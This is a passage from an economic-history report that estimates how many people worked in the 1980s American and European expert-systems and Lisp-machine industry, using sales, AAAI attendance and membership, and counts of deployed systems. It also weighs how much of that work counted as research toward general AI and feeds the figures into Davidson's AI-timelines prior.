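A round figure of $200 million for the Lisp machine market in 1986 is repeated without a clear source, but Symbolics' accounts make it believable. The other makers' shares add up to 42%, which leaves 58%, or $116 million, for Symbolics, close to its actual revenue of $114.2 million in fiscal 1986. Its product revenue alone would have been only 51% of the market, so the reported share probably includes services.

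The fiscal year ended in June, but revenue for the calendar year was probably about the same. A press release from Symbolics (1986) gives revenue of $30.8 million for the quarter to March and $82.4 million for the first nine months of the fiscal year. That leaves $31.8 million for the quarter to June, so growth had nearly stopped, and sales fell in the months that followed.

At $160,000 per employee, a $200 million market implies 1,250 people, and company records give a total of about 1,200 for 1986. This agreement is weak evidence, because Symbolics dominates both figures and the estimates for Texas Instruments and Xerox already relied on market shares. Only LMI's figures test the sales rate independently. Its 13% share of the market would be $26 million, or about $150,000 for each of its 170 employees, which is close to the rate at Symbolics.

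The method works less well in a slump, because companies lose sales faster than they lay people off. Symbolics' revenue fell by 29% between fiscal 1986 and fiscal 1988, while its average headcount fell by only about 6%. Applying the 1986 rate to the 1988 revenue gives about 510 employees, a quarter fewer than it actually had.

### How far the forecasts overshot

INPUT estimated American sales of expert systems, shells and AI programming languages at $55 million in 1984 and $75 million in 1985. The 1985 figure is close to the $74 million that Phillips took from *Business Week*, although one may have been the source of the other.

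INPUT then forecast $470 million for 1989 and advised readers to assume a margin of ten percent. Harmon's total for that year, including the software houses, was about $125 million. An estimate based on the forecast would be 4,700 people instead of 1,250.

Part of the gap comes from what the two sources counted. INPUT included custom work for the Department of Defense, and Harmon admitted that he probably didn't know about some groups doing military work. The comparison is fairer for tools alone. INPUT forecast $170 million for shells and languages in 1989, about twice what Harmon found. Harmon's forecasts, made only a year ahead, were more accurate. He had expected mainframe tools to bring in $25 million in 1989, and they brought in about $22 million.

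Estimates for past years are safer than forecasts, and they can be converted into person-years. INPUT's figures for 1984 and 1985 and Harmon's corrected figures for 1988 and 1989, with 1986 and 1987 filled in by linear interpolation, add up to about $500 million. If sales stayed at the 1989 level through 1992, the total is about $830 million. At $100,000 per person-year, that is 8,300 person-years, compared with 9,300 from the company records.

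This agreement is encouraging but not very strong. A rate of $120,000 would lower the sales estimate to about 7,000 person-years, and using Ovum's higher sales from 1988 on would raise it to nearly 14,000. The estimate also leaves out many staff at young firms with few sales.

### Billion-dollar claims

Sales figures of around $1 billion a year for the industry would mean 10,000 people, at $100,000 in sales per employee. These sales figures are probably so high mainly because they add together largely unrelated things.

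For 1986, INPUT forecast $120 million for expert systems, shells and languages, and $80 million for programs that accept questions in ordinary English. Lisp machines add about $200 million, for a total of about $400 million. Expert systems and the software for building them make up less than a third of that total.

Including robots, machine vision and speech recognition can raise the total. INPUT left them out of its forecast, partly because most commercial products of these kinds matched patterns or followed fixed procedures instead of using AI methods. Including ordinary computers can raise the total further. According to Cutter Information Corp., conventional hardware makers credited expert systems with significant sales, and Sun claimed that about 5% of its revenue came from the AI market. But some of the mainframes that ran expert systems were already in place for other work, and counting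 the price of such a machine as expert-systems revenue would add dozens of nonexistent workers to the estimate.

Other large totals include what companies spent on their own staff, and that money did pay for expert-systems work. The range of $400 million to $1 billion that Butler Cox Foundation cites for American spending in 1986 may include it. The estimate for in-house groups implies about 2,600 people in the United States in mid-1986, who would have cost about $260 million. Adding $120 million for software and services and $200 million for Lisp machines gives $580 million, which is within the range.

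But the range is so wide that almost any reasonable estimate would fit it. With the same allowances for software and machines, it would correspond to between 800 and 6,800 in-house staff.

### Europe and Japan

The vendor total of 9,300 person-years covers only American firms. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) estimates 1986 sales of AI software and services in four European countries at about $80 million: $40 million in Britain, $29 million in West Germany, $9 million in France and $2 million in Italy. For 1991, the report forecasts $750 million in its tables and more than $800 million in its summary. Given INPUT's record in the United States, neither forecast is reliable enough to use.

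Butler Cox gives a range of $80 million to $160 million for Europe in 1986. The lower figure may not be independent of INPUT's estimate, because INPUT is one of the firms whose estimates Butler Cox collected.

European sales were between a sixth and a fifth of American spending in Butler Cox's ranges, and two-fifths of the $200 million that INPUT had forecast for the United States in 1986. Multiplying the American vendors' 9,300 person-years by a sixth and by two-fifths gives a range of 1,550 to 3,700 person-years for Europe.

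Some of that work was done in the United States. Twenty European suppliers told Butler Cox that software made up 55% of their combined revenue, excluding one firm that also sold hardware. Most of the products on sale were American. If half the software revenue went back to American developers, about a quarter of European sales paid for American labour. European vendors would then have contributed about 2,000 person-years (range roughly 1,000 to 3,000).

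The number of suppliers gives a rough check on this estimate. Butler Cox counted at least 100 in western Europe, so $80 million works out to $800,000 each, enough for eight people. That size is believable, since 12 of the 20 suppliers that answered its survey had fewer than 20 professional staff.

Sales figures are probably a poorer guide to the size of the workforce in Europe than in the United States. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from an Ovum report, describes a European business dominated by internal programmes at electronics companies such as Siemens, Bull and Olivetti. Olivetti even preferred to give its products away to large customers, so an estimate based on sales would miss the people who wrote them.

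No comparable sales figure for Japan has turned up, nor has a staff figure, so any total for Japan would be a guess. Butler Cox thought Japanese organisations were behind European ones in both products and use, which suggests that Japan's vendors employed no more people than Europe's. More than half of the products on sale in Japan came from the United States. For example, the Japanese software company CSK had an exclusive licence to distribute IntelliCorp's KEE.

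### What sales figures miss

Resold hardware makes the estimates too high. Applied Expert Systems was developing a financial system to sell together with a Xerox computer, and IntelliCorp sold its genetics software on a Sun workstation. INPUT gives prices of up to $80,000 for a shell and $30,000 for the workstation to run it. A vendor that sold both would report $110,000 in sales, but more than a quarter of that would pay for another company's work. Adding software vendors' sales to hardware makers' sales would count the workstation twice.

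Losses have the opposite effect, and not only at start-ups. Tech Monitor reported that Texas Instruments' industrial automation and AI activities lost money in 1987, partly because of heavy investment, so sales from those activities didn't cover the cost of everyone who worked on them.

The largest omission is in-house staff. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (White, 1989) reports INPUT's telephone interviews with 40 people who worked directly with expert systems, mostly in finance. In 95% of the sample, the employees who used the finished systems neither built nor modified them. The builders were almost always programmers, and the same person usually wrote the rules, connected the system to other software and fixed any problems with running it. White called the idea that end users developed their own systems a "fiction", although some did in Du Pont's programme.

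Vendors' revenue doesn't include the salaries of programmers who built expert systems at the companies that bought the tools. Most mid-sized tools cost between $5,000 and $8,000, which paid for less than a month of the vendor's labour at $100,000 per person-year. A programmer at a bank could then spend years using the tool without adding anything more to the vendor's sales.

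## Estimates from conference attendance, memberships and systems built

Membership in the field's main society and attendance at its yearly conference are clues to how many in-house programmers were not counted in sales figures, since some of them joined or attended. The number of systems they finished is another clue.

### Who went to the conferences

About 800 AI researchers attended the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), at Stanford in 1980, according to *AAAI-86* by Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues. The expert-systems boom then raised attendance for several years. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the higher attendance brought the association a substantial income.

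The usual attendance figures for later conferences are 5,400 in 1986 and just under 5,100 in 1987. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, a review of the trade show, gives 5,100 for 1986, so somebody may have put a figure under the wrong year, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The fullest breakdown of attendance is for 1988. Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, report 5,588 paid attendees, 1,731 exhibitor staff and 185 members of the press. The total is 7,504, about a third more than the number who paid. The 96 exhibitors sent an average of 18 people each, many of whom must already be in the vendors' headcounts.

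| Occupation | Share of paid attendees, 1988 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 14% | 780 |
| Engineers | 13.2% | 740 |
| Management | 13% | 730 |
| Programmers and analysts | 10.5% | 590 |
| Deans, professors and teachers | 8% | 450 |
| Project leaders | 6% | 340 |
| Consultants | 5.7% | 320 |
| Systems analysts | 4.3% | 240 |
| Not accounted for | 25.3% | 1,410 |

The published list has no category for students or investors, who are probably among the 1,410. Salespeople mostly came as exhibitor staff, and buyers could be managers or engineers. Engineers, programmers, analysts, project leaders and consultants add up to about 2,200 people, or 40% of those who paid.

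Even among those 2,200, many may have come to learn about AI because they didn't yet work on it. AAAI (1985) reported that the tutorials at its 1984 conference brought in about $537,000, compared with $363,000 for everything else. About 2,600 people took the tutorials. The 1988 conference filled 4,300 tutorial seats, though a person could take more than one tutorial.

Attendance is also a poor guide to changes in employment. More people paid to attend in 1988 than in either of the two previous years, although Symbolics, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had all been cutting jobs, and some people may have attended to look for work.

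AAAI started a separate conference for working applications in 1989. AAAI council minutes suggest it drew about 495 people, less than a tenth of the attendance at the main conference the year before. The applications conference was new and had a narrower subject, but its audience was probably more representative of the people who had put systems into use.

### From members to practitioners

AAAI's membership doubled in the year to August 1984 and had doubled again by about 1987.

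| Date | AAAI members |
|---|---|
| About August 1983 | 3,000 |
| August 1984 | 6,100 |
| Start of 1985 | 7,492 |
| End of March 1985 | 8,651 |
| End of 1987 | about 13,000 (estimated from dues) |
| 1990 | about 13,000 |

The 1987 figure comes from the accounts that Clancey and Mazzetti published. At the end of that year AAAI held $166,481 in dues for the unexpired part of its memberships. If people renewed evenly through the year, the average member had six months left, so a full year's dues were about $333,000. At $25 each, that is about 13,300 members. Students paid only $15, so the true number may have been a little higher. The council was discussing a decline in membership by January 1989, but AAAI still had about 13,000 members worldwide in late 1990.

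Turning members into a number of industry practitioners takes three assumptions:

- **The share of members who worked in industry.** At the 1988 conference, 27% of attendees came from plainly commercial employers such as manufacturers, software firms and banks. Another 43% came under "research, education, consultants", which mixes universities with private firms. Half is a reasonable guess.
- **The share of industry members who built or studied AI systems.** Among the 1988 attendees who gave an occupation, 53% had one of the five practical jobs that make up the 2,200, and 72% did if research scientists count too. The estimate uses 60%.
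- **The share of all practitioners who joined AAAI.** There is no evidence for this except that membership was cheap.

With these assumptions, 13,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 gives 3,900 practitioners among the members. If half of all practitioners joined, there were 7,800 in total. The table shows how much the total depends on these guesses.

| Share of members in industry | If 25% of practitioners joined | If 50% joined | If 75% joined |
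|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,400 | 4,700 | 3,100 |
| 50% | 15,600 | 7,800 | 5,200 |
| 70% | 21,800 | 10,900 | 7,300 |

Company records and case reports imply about 5,600 full-time technical staff at the start of 1988, across all four layers of the workforce. The middle estimate of 7,800 is higher, but it includes people who worked on AI only part of the time and people who worked on vision, speech or robots. In Kernoff's 1986 directory, expert systems take up only 25 of the 109 pages of entries on people and their work, though the share of AAAI's industrial members who worked on expert systems was probably much larger.

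The share of practitioners who joined AAAI is the weakest part of the estimate. A Du Pont chemist who had written one small system had hardly any reason to join a scientific society, unlike a Teknowledge engineer. In a survey that the AAAI council discussed in 1990, members asked for more industrial and practical content, which suggests that practitioners who weren't members saw little reason to join.

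AAAI's archives may not show how many people worked in the industry or how much of their work was AI research. In 1985 the association warned members that people posing as its staff were asking for personnel histories, salaries and details of how companies were organized. It said it had never wanted or needed such information.

### Counts of trained specialists

No count of the industry's knowledge engineers has turned up in publications from the time. The nearest figure covers only people with doctorates. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1985 that the top universities had about 60 faculty members in expert systems, language understanding and vision. Together they produced about 30 PhDs a year, half of whom took jobs in industry.

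The figures came from a paper that the AI researcher David Waltz wrote for a National Science Foundation workshop in January 1983, and from a personal communication with another researcher, Azriel Rosenfeld, in April 1984. They therefore predate most of the boom, and they leave out lesser-known universities and other parts of AI.

At 15 a year, the top universities would have sent industry only 150 new PhDs in these subjects over a decade, while AAAI gained about 3,100 members in one year. Most of the new members therefore can't have been newly trained researchers. Mazzetti and colleagues wrote in 1985 that most members seemed mainly interested in engineering and applications.

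The number of "trained AI specialists" depends almost entirely on what training counts. If only a doctorate counts, industry probably had a few hundred. Including people who completed DEC's year-long programme would add many more, and including those who took two-day courses would add 800 at Du Pont alone by April 1987.

### Counts of systems

Gevarter's *An Overview of Expert Systems* (1982), a report for NASA, described expert systems as only beginning to leave the universities. A few years later, exhibit text from the Computer Museum in Boston put the number in industrial use at several hundred. One example it gave was a system that Campbell Soup built with help from Texas Instruments to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilized canned food.

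| Date | Number of systems | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1986 | several hundred | systems in industrial use |
| About 1987 | 50 | in use at IBM |
| About 1987 | 200 | in use at Du Pont |
| Early 1990 | several hundred | working mid-sized to large systems, United States |
| Early 1990 | several thousand | working small to mid-sized systems, United States |

The 1990 figures are Paul Harmon's, from the Cutter Information Corp. newsletter. The larger systems he counted did strategically important work for a company, while the smaller ones did modest tasks such as running help desks and troubleshooting equipment. Harmon gave only rough counts, which come from the same informal survey of vendors and users as his sales figures.

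These counts don't all use the same definition of a system. Du Pont expected to have 2,000 systems by 1990. If it came close, either Du Pont had a large share of Harmon's "several thousand" or Harmon left out the smallest programs. The 1986 figure may leave out systems that companies hadn't publicized, because a museum was less likely to hear about them.

The 1989 applications conference received about 100 submissions, which gives a rough check on the number of larger systems. If a quarter to a third of the teams with a substantial system submitted to it, there were 300 to 400 such systems, consistent with the estimate of "several hundred". The researcher John Durkin later compiled a catalogue of expert systems, which would be a better source than any of these estimates because a reader could check its entries for duplicates and for systems that never went into use.

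### Why copies sold don't count builders

VP-Expert was a shell for personal computers. It cost $249, and often less, and had sold about 60,000 copies by early 1990. Counting each copy as one person working for one year would give 60,000 person-years, more than the 47,000 estimated for the whole industry from company records and case reports.

Most copies of cheap shells probably never produced a working system. Harmon thought that schools and individuals who wanted to experiment accounted for most sales of small tools, and that even VP-Expert was too difficult for people who weren't programmers. Phillips writes that one of the industry's main mistakes was selling tools to customers who lacked the expertise to use them. Even if people had built 3,000 small systems with VP-Expert alone, that would be only one for every 20 copies. Du Pont had about one system in use for every four people it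 trained, but those people had taken a course and worked for an employer that wanted results.

Sales of more expensive tools are a somewhat better guide. Harmon estimated that vendors sold 3,500 mid-sized tools in the United States in 1988 and 4,500 in 1989. They also sold about 175 mainframe tools in 1988 and 237 in 1989. Companies often bought one or a few mainframe copies of a tool, then many personal-computer copies so that their programmers could learn it and test ideas.

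If each of the 8,000 mid-sized copies kept one person busy for a quarter of the year, they would account for 2,000 full-time builders. But a tenth of the year is just as believable, and that gives only 800.

Counting licences can understate or overstate the number of people who built systems. A single site licence could cover many programmers. Aion also sold large numbers of runtime licences, which let a customer run a finished system but not build a new one. A bank that gave one system to 200 clerks could therefore buy 200 licences without employing any more builders.

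### Effort per system

Published reports seldom include the number of person-years a system took. Gevarter quotes Richard Duda, an expert-systems researcher at SRI, who wrote in 1981 that most existing rule-based systems had hundreds of rules, usually obtained by "interviewing experts for weeks or months". That time does not include programming, testing or later changes.

Inference's first prototype for American Express had 520 rules and took six months to build. The size of the team isn't known. If four people worked on it full-time, the prototype took two person-years, and at the same pace a system of 1,300 rules would take five person-years.

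The number of rules in a system is only a loose measure of the effort it took, though. Ingersoll Rand's newly trained employees built systems of 700 and 1,500 rules within months, while XCON needed permanent staff long after it was finished. Five person-years is a plausible average for a mid-sized or large system, but it is an assumption.

Small systems are assumed to have taken 0.25 person-years, or three months, each. That is longer than the one month assumed for Du Pont's systems, because Harmon's group also includes some mid-sized ones.

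| Assumption | Larger systems | Person-years each | Smaller systems | Person-years each | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 300 | 5 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 2,250 |
| More systems | 700 | 5 | 7,000 | 0.25 | 5,250 |
| More effort | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 4,500 |

In the central case, the 300 larger systems account for two-thirds of the work. Staff records from a few dozen of these projects would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of small systems.

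### Abandoned prototypes and maintenance

Harmon counted only working systems, so the central total of 2,250 person-years leaves out failed projects, of which there were probably many. In the Butler Cox survey of 1987, nearly five times as many companies had pilots, experiments or systems in development as had a system in operation. Some of those projects later went into use, but others left no working system to count in 1990.

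If companies abandoned two prototypes for every system they finished, and each prototype took a third of the effort of a finished system, the abandoned prototypes add 1,500 person-years. Maintenance adds another 1,350 if it took a fifth of the original effort each year and the average system had been running for three years. With both additions, the total rises to 5,100 person-years by early 1990.

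Case reports imply that in-house groups in the United States had done much more technical work by the same date, about 11,300 person-years, with a range of roughly 4,300 to 27,000. The gap between the two estimates is even wider because vendors' engineers built some of the systems that Harmon counted. Assuming 700 larger systems and 7,000 smaller ones, with the same allowances for failure and maintenance, would raise the output-based estimate to 11,900 person-years. But Harmon's figures tended to be a little high, so there is no good reason to prefer the largest numbers consistent with his wording. The in-house groups were probably smaller at their peak than the case reports suggest.

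In-house groups also seem to have lasted beyond the end of 1992, by which time the estimate from case reports assumed they had shrunk to nothing. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a US Commerce Department survey, estimates that North American corporations developed $171 million worth of expert systems for themselves in 1993. At $100,000 per person-year, that work would have employed about 1,700 people.

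A lower peak and a slower decline would fit both findings. In-house staff in the United States might have grown to 2,400 at the start of 1988, instead of about 3,700, and then fallen to 1,700 by the middle of 1993. They would then have done about 7,900 person-years of technical work by early 1990, and about 16,400 person-years of all kinds of work through 1992. Adding a fifth for Europe brings the total to 19,700, only about a tenth below the earlier estimate of 22,000.

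## Whether the work counts as research toward general AI

Most of the industry's technical staff wrote rules for individual businesses. Smaller groups built shells, designed Lisp machines or worked in laboratories. How much of this work counts as research toward general AI depends on the definition of research, and three reasonable definitions give very different answers.

### Three tests

The OECD's Frascati Manual has the broadest definition, with five criteria for research and development. The work has to aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and produce results that others could reproduce. A company's findings must be new to its whole industry, so copying a competitor's method doesn't qualify. Adapting or customizing existing knowledge doesn't qualify either, unless the work tries to advance the state of the art.

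The definition covers basic research, which has no particular use in view, and applied research, which has a practical aim. It also covers experimental development, which uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new or better products. Experimental development is easy to confuse with product development, which the OECD's *Differentiating Experimental Development* (2019) describes as the process of bringing a product to market, from the first idea to the sale.

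Software work is hard to classify as research. The OECD, in *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), warns that many software projects don't fully meet the requirements for novelty, creativity and uncertainty. It advises companies to keep records that separate research from other work on the same project. Some vendors may have kept such records in the 1980s, because the United States introduced a tax credit for research in 1981. Any tax records that survive would be better evidence than job titles.

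A second test is the set of budget categories the Pentagon uses for the research it pays for. Category 6.1 is basic research, 6.2 is applied research aimed at a military need, and 6.3 is building and testing prototypes. Higher numbers cover systems that the armed forces plan to put into service. The categories show how close a project is to use, but not whether it has anything to do with artificial intelligence, so a new radar and an expert system could both be 6.3 projects.

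The strictest test is whether a result could help somebody build general AI. To pass, it has to apply beyond one narrow field and reach other researchers. An airline's secret pricing system fails both requirements, however clever it was. A serious attempt at a problem that researchers must solve to build general AI still counts as research toward it, even if the approach turned out to be wrong.

### Four kinds of work

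When Inference's engineers began writing American Express's credit rules, they could not be sure that a program would make credit decisions well. The first prototype might therefore count as experimental development, but updating its rules afterwards would not. Similarly, John McDermott's first version of XCON was research, but the DEC staff who added rules for each new computer were doing maintenance. Most in-house groups probably never built anything as new as either prototype.

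These systems left AI researchers very little to use. Senator sees the systematic recording of knowledge in particular fields as an overlooked benefit of the boom, but most of the rules belonged to companies that had no reason to publish them.

The first versions of the expert-system shells KEE and ART probably pass the OECD's test, since each combined several AI methods in one product and nobody knew how well the combination would work. Converting ART to run on another make of computer doesn't pass. ART influenced CLIPS, a rule-based tool that NASA created in the mid-1980s. Senator says that Oracle and other database companies later built rule processing into their own products. Business programmers seem to have gained more from this work than AI researchers.

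**Lisp machines and their software.** Designing a new processor or programming environment is computing research, which helps AI only indirectly, by giving researchers better tools. AI laboratories did buy the machines and presumably finished some of their work sooner, but within a few years they could have used ordinary workstations. Senator adds that C++, Java and other languages replaced Lisp in much AI work. The most lasting result may be Common Lisp, a standard version of Lisp that people still use. Two of Symbolics' founders, David Moon and Dan Weinreb, helped design it.

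**Cyc.** Of the four kinds of work, only Cyc aimed directly at general AI. Some of the work on it was routine, such as copying the entry for one alloy to make another's. But routine work can be a necessary part of research, and the OECD's definition of research staff includes technicians. Senator calls Cyc perhaps the most significant of the boom's positive results. Even so, today's large language models got their general knowledge from text, not from hand-written entries like Cyc's.

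| Kind of work | OECD definition | Nearest Pentagon category | Could it help build general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for one customer | some first prototypes | mostly past 6.3 | hardly at all |
| Shells | first versions, not conversions | 6.2 to 6.3 | a little |
| Lisp machines and their software | new designs, not support | 6.2 to 6.3 | indirectly |
| Cyc | nearly all | 6.1 to 6.2 | yes, if its theory was right |

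The third column is only an analogy for work that the Pentagon didn't pay for.

### Was knowledge the route to general AI?

The best case for giving rule-writing a high weight starts from Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* argued that programs get most of their power from knowledge of their subject rather than from clever reasoning. Its main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules. One compound, with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, had about 43 million possible arrangements. Knowing how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 15 million. Rules for reading one kind of laboratory measurement, along with some basic chemistry, cut it to about 1.1 million, and rules for reading a second kind left only one. A computer would have had to be 43 million times faster to match this by brute force.

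Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. They also thought that existing reasoning methods were good enough for general intelligence, and that programs lacked the necessary knowledge. If they were right, thousands of people at banks and factories were producing the main thing that general AI needed.

But the same paper explains why their work didn't add up to general AI. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine will still hold large parts, though small ones might fall through. An expert system that schedules work for the factory can't adapt in this way, because its builders left out everything about the machine that they didn't need. Each system simplified the world differently, so connecting hundreds of them would not produce a more general one. Lenat and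 Feigenbaum thought a more general system would need a huge store of everyday knowledge, and the purpose of Cyc was to build that store, which they expected to take about two person-centuries of work.

They also argued that a program is an experiment only if it can surprise the person who built it. By this standard, they classed most expert-systems work as using the computer as an "engineering workhorse". Feigenbaum, a founder of two of the Gang of Four companies, had a commercial reason to describe the work in grander terms, so this classification is strong evidence for giving it a low weight as research toward general AI.

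John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had made a related criticism three years earlier in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He described telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic, which would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had information about bacteria, tests and drugs but none about illness or death. It also never compared two patients, so it would have been hard to make it learn from experience.

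Answering a question from the audience, McCarthy said that many useful programs could do without common sense, including MYCIN, where the doctor was supposed to supply it. But his 1983 draft abstract, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, states that general intelligence does require common sense.

Both sides therefore agreed that ordinary expert systems lacked something essential to general AI, but they disagreed about how to supply it. McCarthy thought researchers needed new methods of reasoning as well as more facts. For example, if you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired, then change your mind again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Standard logic never lets a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, and McCarthy had been working on a form of logic that did. If McCarthy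 was right, typing facts into Cyc would not have been enough, so his argument affects how much Cyc should count as research toward general AI much more than it affects how much a bank's credit rules should.

Later events partly support both positions. Large language models hold a vast range of knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a general system must. But they had expected that people would need to enter a large stock of knowledge by hand before a program could learn quickly by itself, and this turned out to be unnecessary. Lenat seems to have known that success was unlikely. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that people who get a "2-10% chance" of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

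In 2026, Senator listed much the same faults as McCarthy had: expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their subject, had no common sense and couldn't learn. He also credited the boom with new research directions, including using machine learning to build knowledge bases automatically. So the industry may have helped general AI partly by showing what didn't work. That is a reason to give the early systems some weight as research, but not the later ones much, because researchers learned almost nothing from one more company finding rules expensive to maintain after hundreds already had.

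### Worries about hiring in 1984

People in the field were already arguing during the boom about who was doing research. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the transcript of a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference on whether AI was heading for a collapse. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, described a worst case in which every start-up failed, large companies lost interest and research money disappeared, but he didn't think it was likely. John McDermott, who had created XCON, was also fairly relaxed. He thought customers who got something useful would not abandon AI just because they had hoped for more.

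Roger Schank, a Yale professor who had started a company himself, was much more worried. Xerox, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them. Schank found that many of their members had learned the subject from a book. He expected the groups to disappoint their employers, who would then complain to the government about AI.

A man from a Fortune 50 company replied that his four-person group knew very little about AI and had never claimed to do research. He expected its members to become something like systems analysts. Schank said he would be more comfortable if the company called them "smart programmers who are working on some hard problems". This is only one company, but the man had no reason to understate its work, and a count of corporate "AI groups" would have included his group.

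The panel also worried about universities. Schank said someone at the Pentagon's research agency had told him that it had more research money than researchers to spend it. Ron Ohlander, who worked at the agency, said the industry had grown so fast that it had no engineers of its own, so scientists who would otherwise have done research were doing engineering. An audience member complained that applications had "siphoned off" people with doctorates, and added that companies were also training a new kind of worker, who started with a book and a tutorial and became fairly capable after a year or more on the job. Schank welcomed these people but insisted that they were not researchers.

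### Did firms add researchers or move them?

A researcher who moves from a university to a company does not add to the world's total research effort just by moving. If 100 researchers leave universities for AI companies, continue the same research, and nobody replaces them, company records will show 100 more researcher-years each year and university records will show 100 fewer.

The total amount of research falls if companies hire researchers and give them other work. If 100 full-time researchers move to companies and spend only a tenth of their time on research, they contribute 10 researcher-years a year instead of 100, and the total falls by 90. A historian who looked only at company records would see a gain of 10.

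Companies could still have increased the total by turning people from other fields into researchers, or by paying for equipment that made existing researchers more productive. Universities could also have filled the empty posts. But if the Pentagon's research agency really had more money than researchers to spend it on, replacements were hard to find. Only about 15 new PhDs a year went from the top universities into industry, and both Schank and Ohlander said companies were mostly retraining their own staff. The industry therefore seems to have brought many people into AI, but few of them as researchers.

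### Choosing research weights

The research weight is the fraction of technical work that counts as research toward general AI. The total for the industry is the sum over the layers of the workforce:

**research person-years = sum of (person-years × technical share × research weight)**

For the software vendors, with about 10,600 person-years and a technical share of about half, three different weights give these results:

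| Research weight for the vendors | Calculation | Research person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,600 × 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10,600 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10,600 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2,650 |

Raising the technical share from 40% to 65% increases the result by about 60%, while raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by five. Better staff records would therefore improve the estimate less than agreement on what counts as research, which archival evidence can't settle.

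Giving zero weight to all work outside the laboratories is a little too strict. Mitchell Waldrop, a *Science* journalist on the 1984 panel, pointed out that Sadi Carnot was an engineer trying to understand the efficiency of steam engines, and that such work led to thermodynamics. Practical work on expert systems could have led to discoveries in the same way, and it did produce some useful lessons, such as how much knowledge a narrow task requires. But most steam engineers didn't discover thermodynamics, and it would be odd to count them all as physicists.

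A weight of 0.5 for the vendors is much too high. It would mean that customer projects, which took up most of their technical labour, were nearly half research. B. Chandrasekaran, an Ohio State researcher on the same panel, described commercial applications as "10% AI and 90% other". Since most of that 10% was existing AI rather than new research, 0.1 looks like an upper limit for ordinary customer work.

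The weights below are judgements based on the strictest test. They count serious attempts as well as successes.

| Kind of work | Central weight | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for one customer or employer | 0.01 | 0–0.05 |
| Creating and maintaining shells | 0.2 | 0.05–0.5 |
| Lisp machines and their software | 0.1 | 0–0.3 |
| Cyc | 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Commercial research laboratories as a whole | 0.5 | 0.25–0.75 |

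Shells took up at most about a fifth of the vendors' technical work, and most of the rest was for customers. With a weight of 0.2 for shell work and 0.01 for the rest, the vendors' average is about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or roughly 0.05. In-house groups and consultancies get a weight of 0.01, because almost all of their technical staff applied tools that others had designed.

The laboratories get 0.5 because many of their projects, such as those at Advanced Decision Systems, were applied work for a particular customer, while others dealt with vision, language and learning, which general AI needs. A reader who counts all serious AI research could reasonably use 0.75 or more. The choice matters most for the laboratories because they had the highest share of real researchers.

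### How past effort enters a forecast

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how such a count can affect a forecast. Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely someone should consider general AI if they knew only how much effort had gone into it and that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2020. His definition of general AI is slightly stricter than the usual one because it also requires the programs to cost no more than the people they replace.

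The method treats past effort as a series of failed trials. Before any trials, the forecaster picks a probability that the first one will succeed. Davidson's central choice is 1 in 300 for a year of work by the whole field, based on how long other ambitious technologies took. Each failure then lowers the chance for the next trial a little. With Davidson's preferred settings, the chance of success in a coming period is approximately

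**future trials ÷ (starting number + failed trials + future trials)**

where the starting number is 300 if the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failed years, and there were 16 more to come by the end of 2036. The chance of general AI by then is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

This version doesn't account for how many people were working. Another version counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. Davidson assumes that a typical research field's total grows by 4.3% a year, which is about 4.2 trials, so the starting number rises from 300 to about 1,265. AI's total grew faster, at an assumed 11% a year, or about 10.5 trials. That gives 671 failed trials by 2020 and another 168 trials by 2036. The chance becomes 168 ÷ (1,265 + 671 + 168), or about 8%.

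Using percentages reflects the idea that early research makes more difference than the same amount of research later. It also means that 1,000 extra researcher-years matter a lot when the total is 2,000 but very little when it is 200,000.

Davidson's 11% is based on growth in published papers over the 20 years before 2019, so it doesn't measure growth in the 1980s. He also gives no figure for total researcher-years, which we would need to calculate the effect of the 1980s. If we guess that people had done 100 researcher-years of AI work by the end of 1956, growth of 11% a year would bring the total to about 80,000 by 2020.

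The four layers of the 1980s workforce supplied about 29,000 technical person-years, including European vendors and using the revised size of the in-house groups. The table adds different fractions of this to the total of 80,000 and assumes the same number of new researcher-years after 2020 in every case.

| Weight for all technical work in the 1980s industry | Researcher-years added | Chance of general AI by 2036 |
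|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 2,900 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 14,500 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 29,000 | 6.8% |

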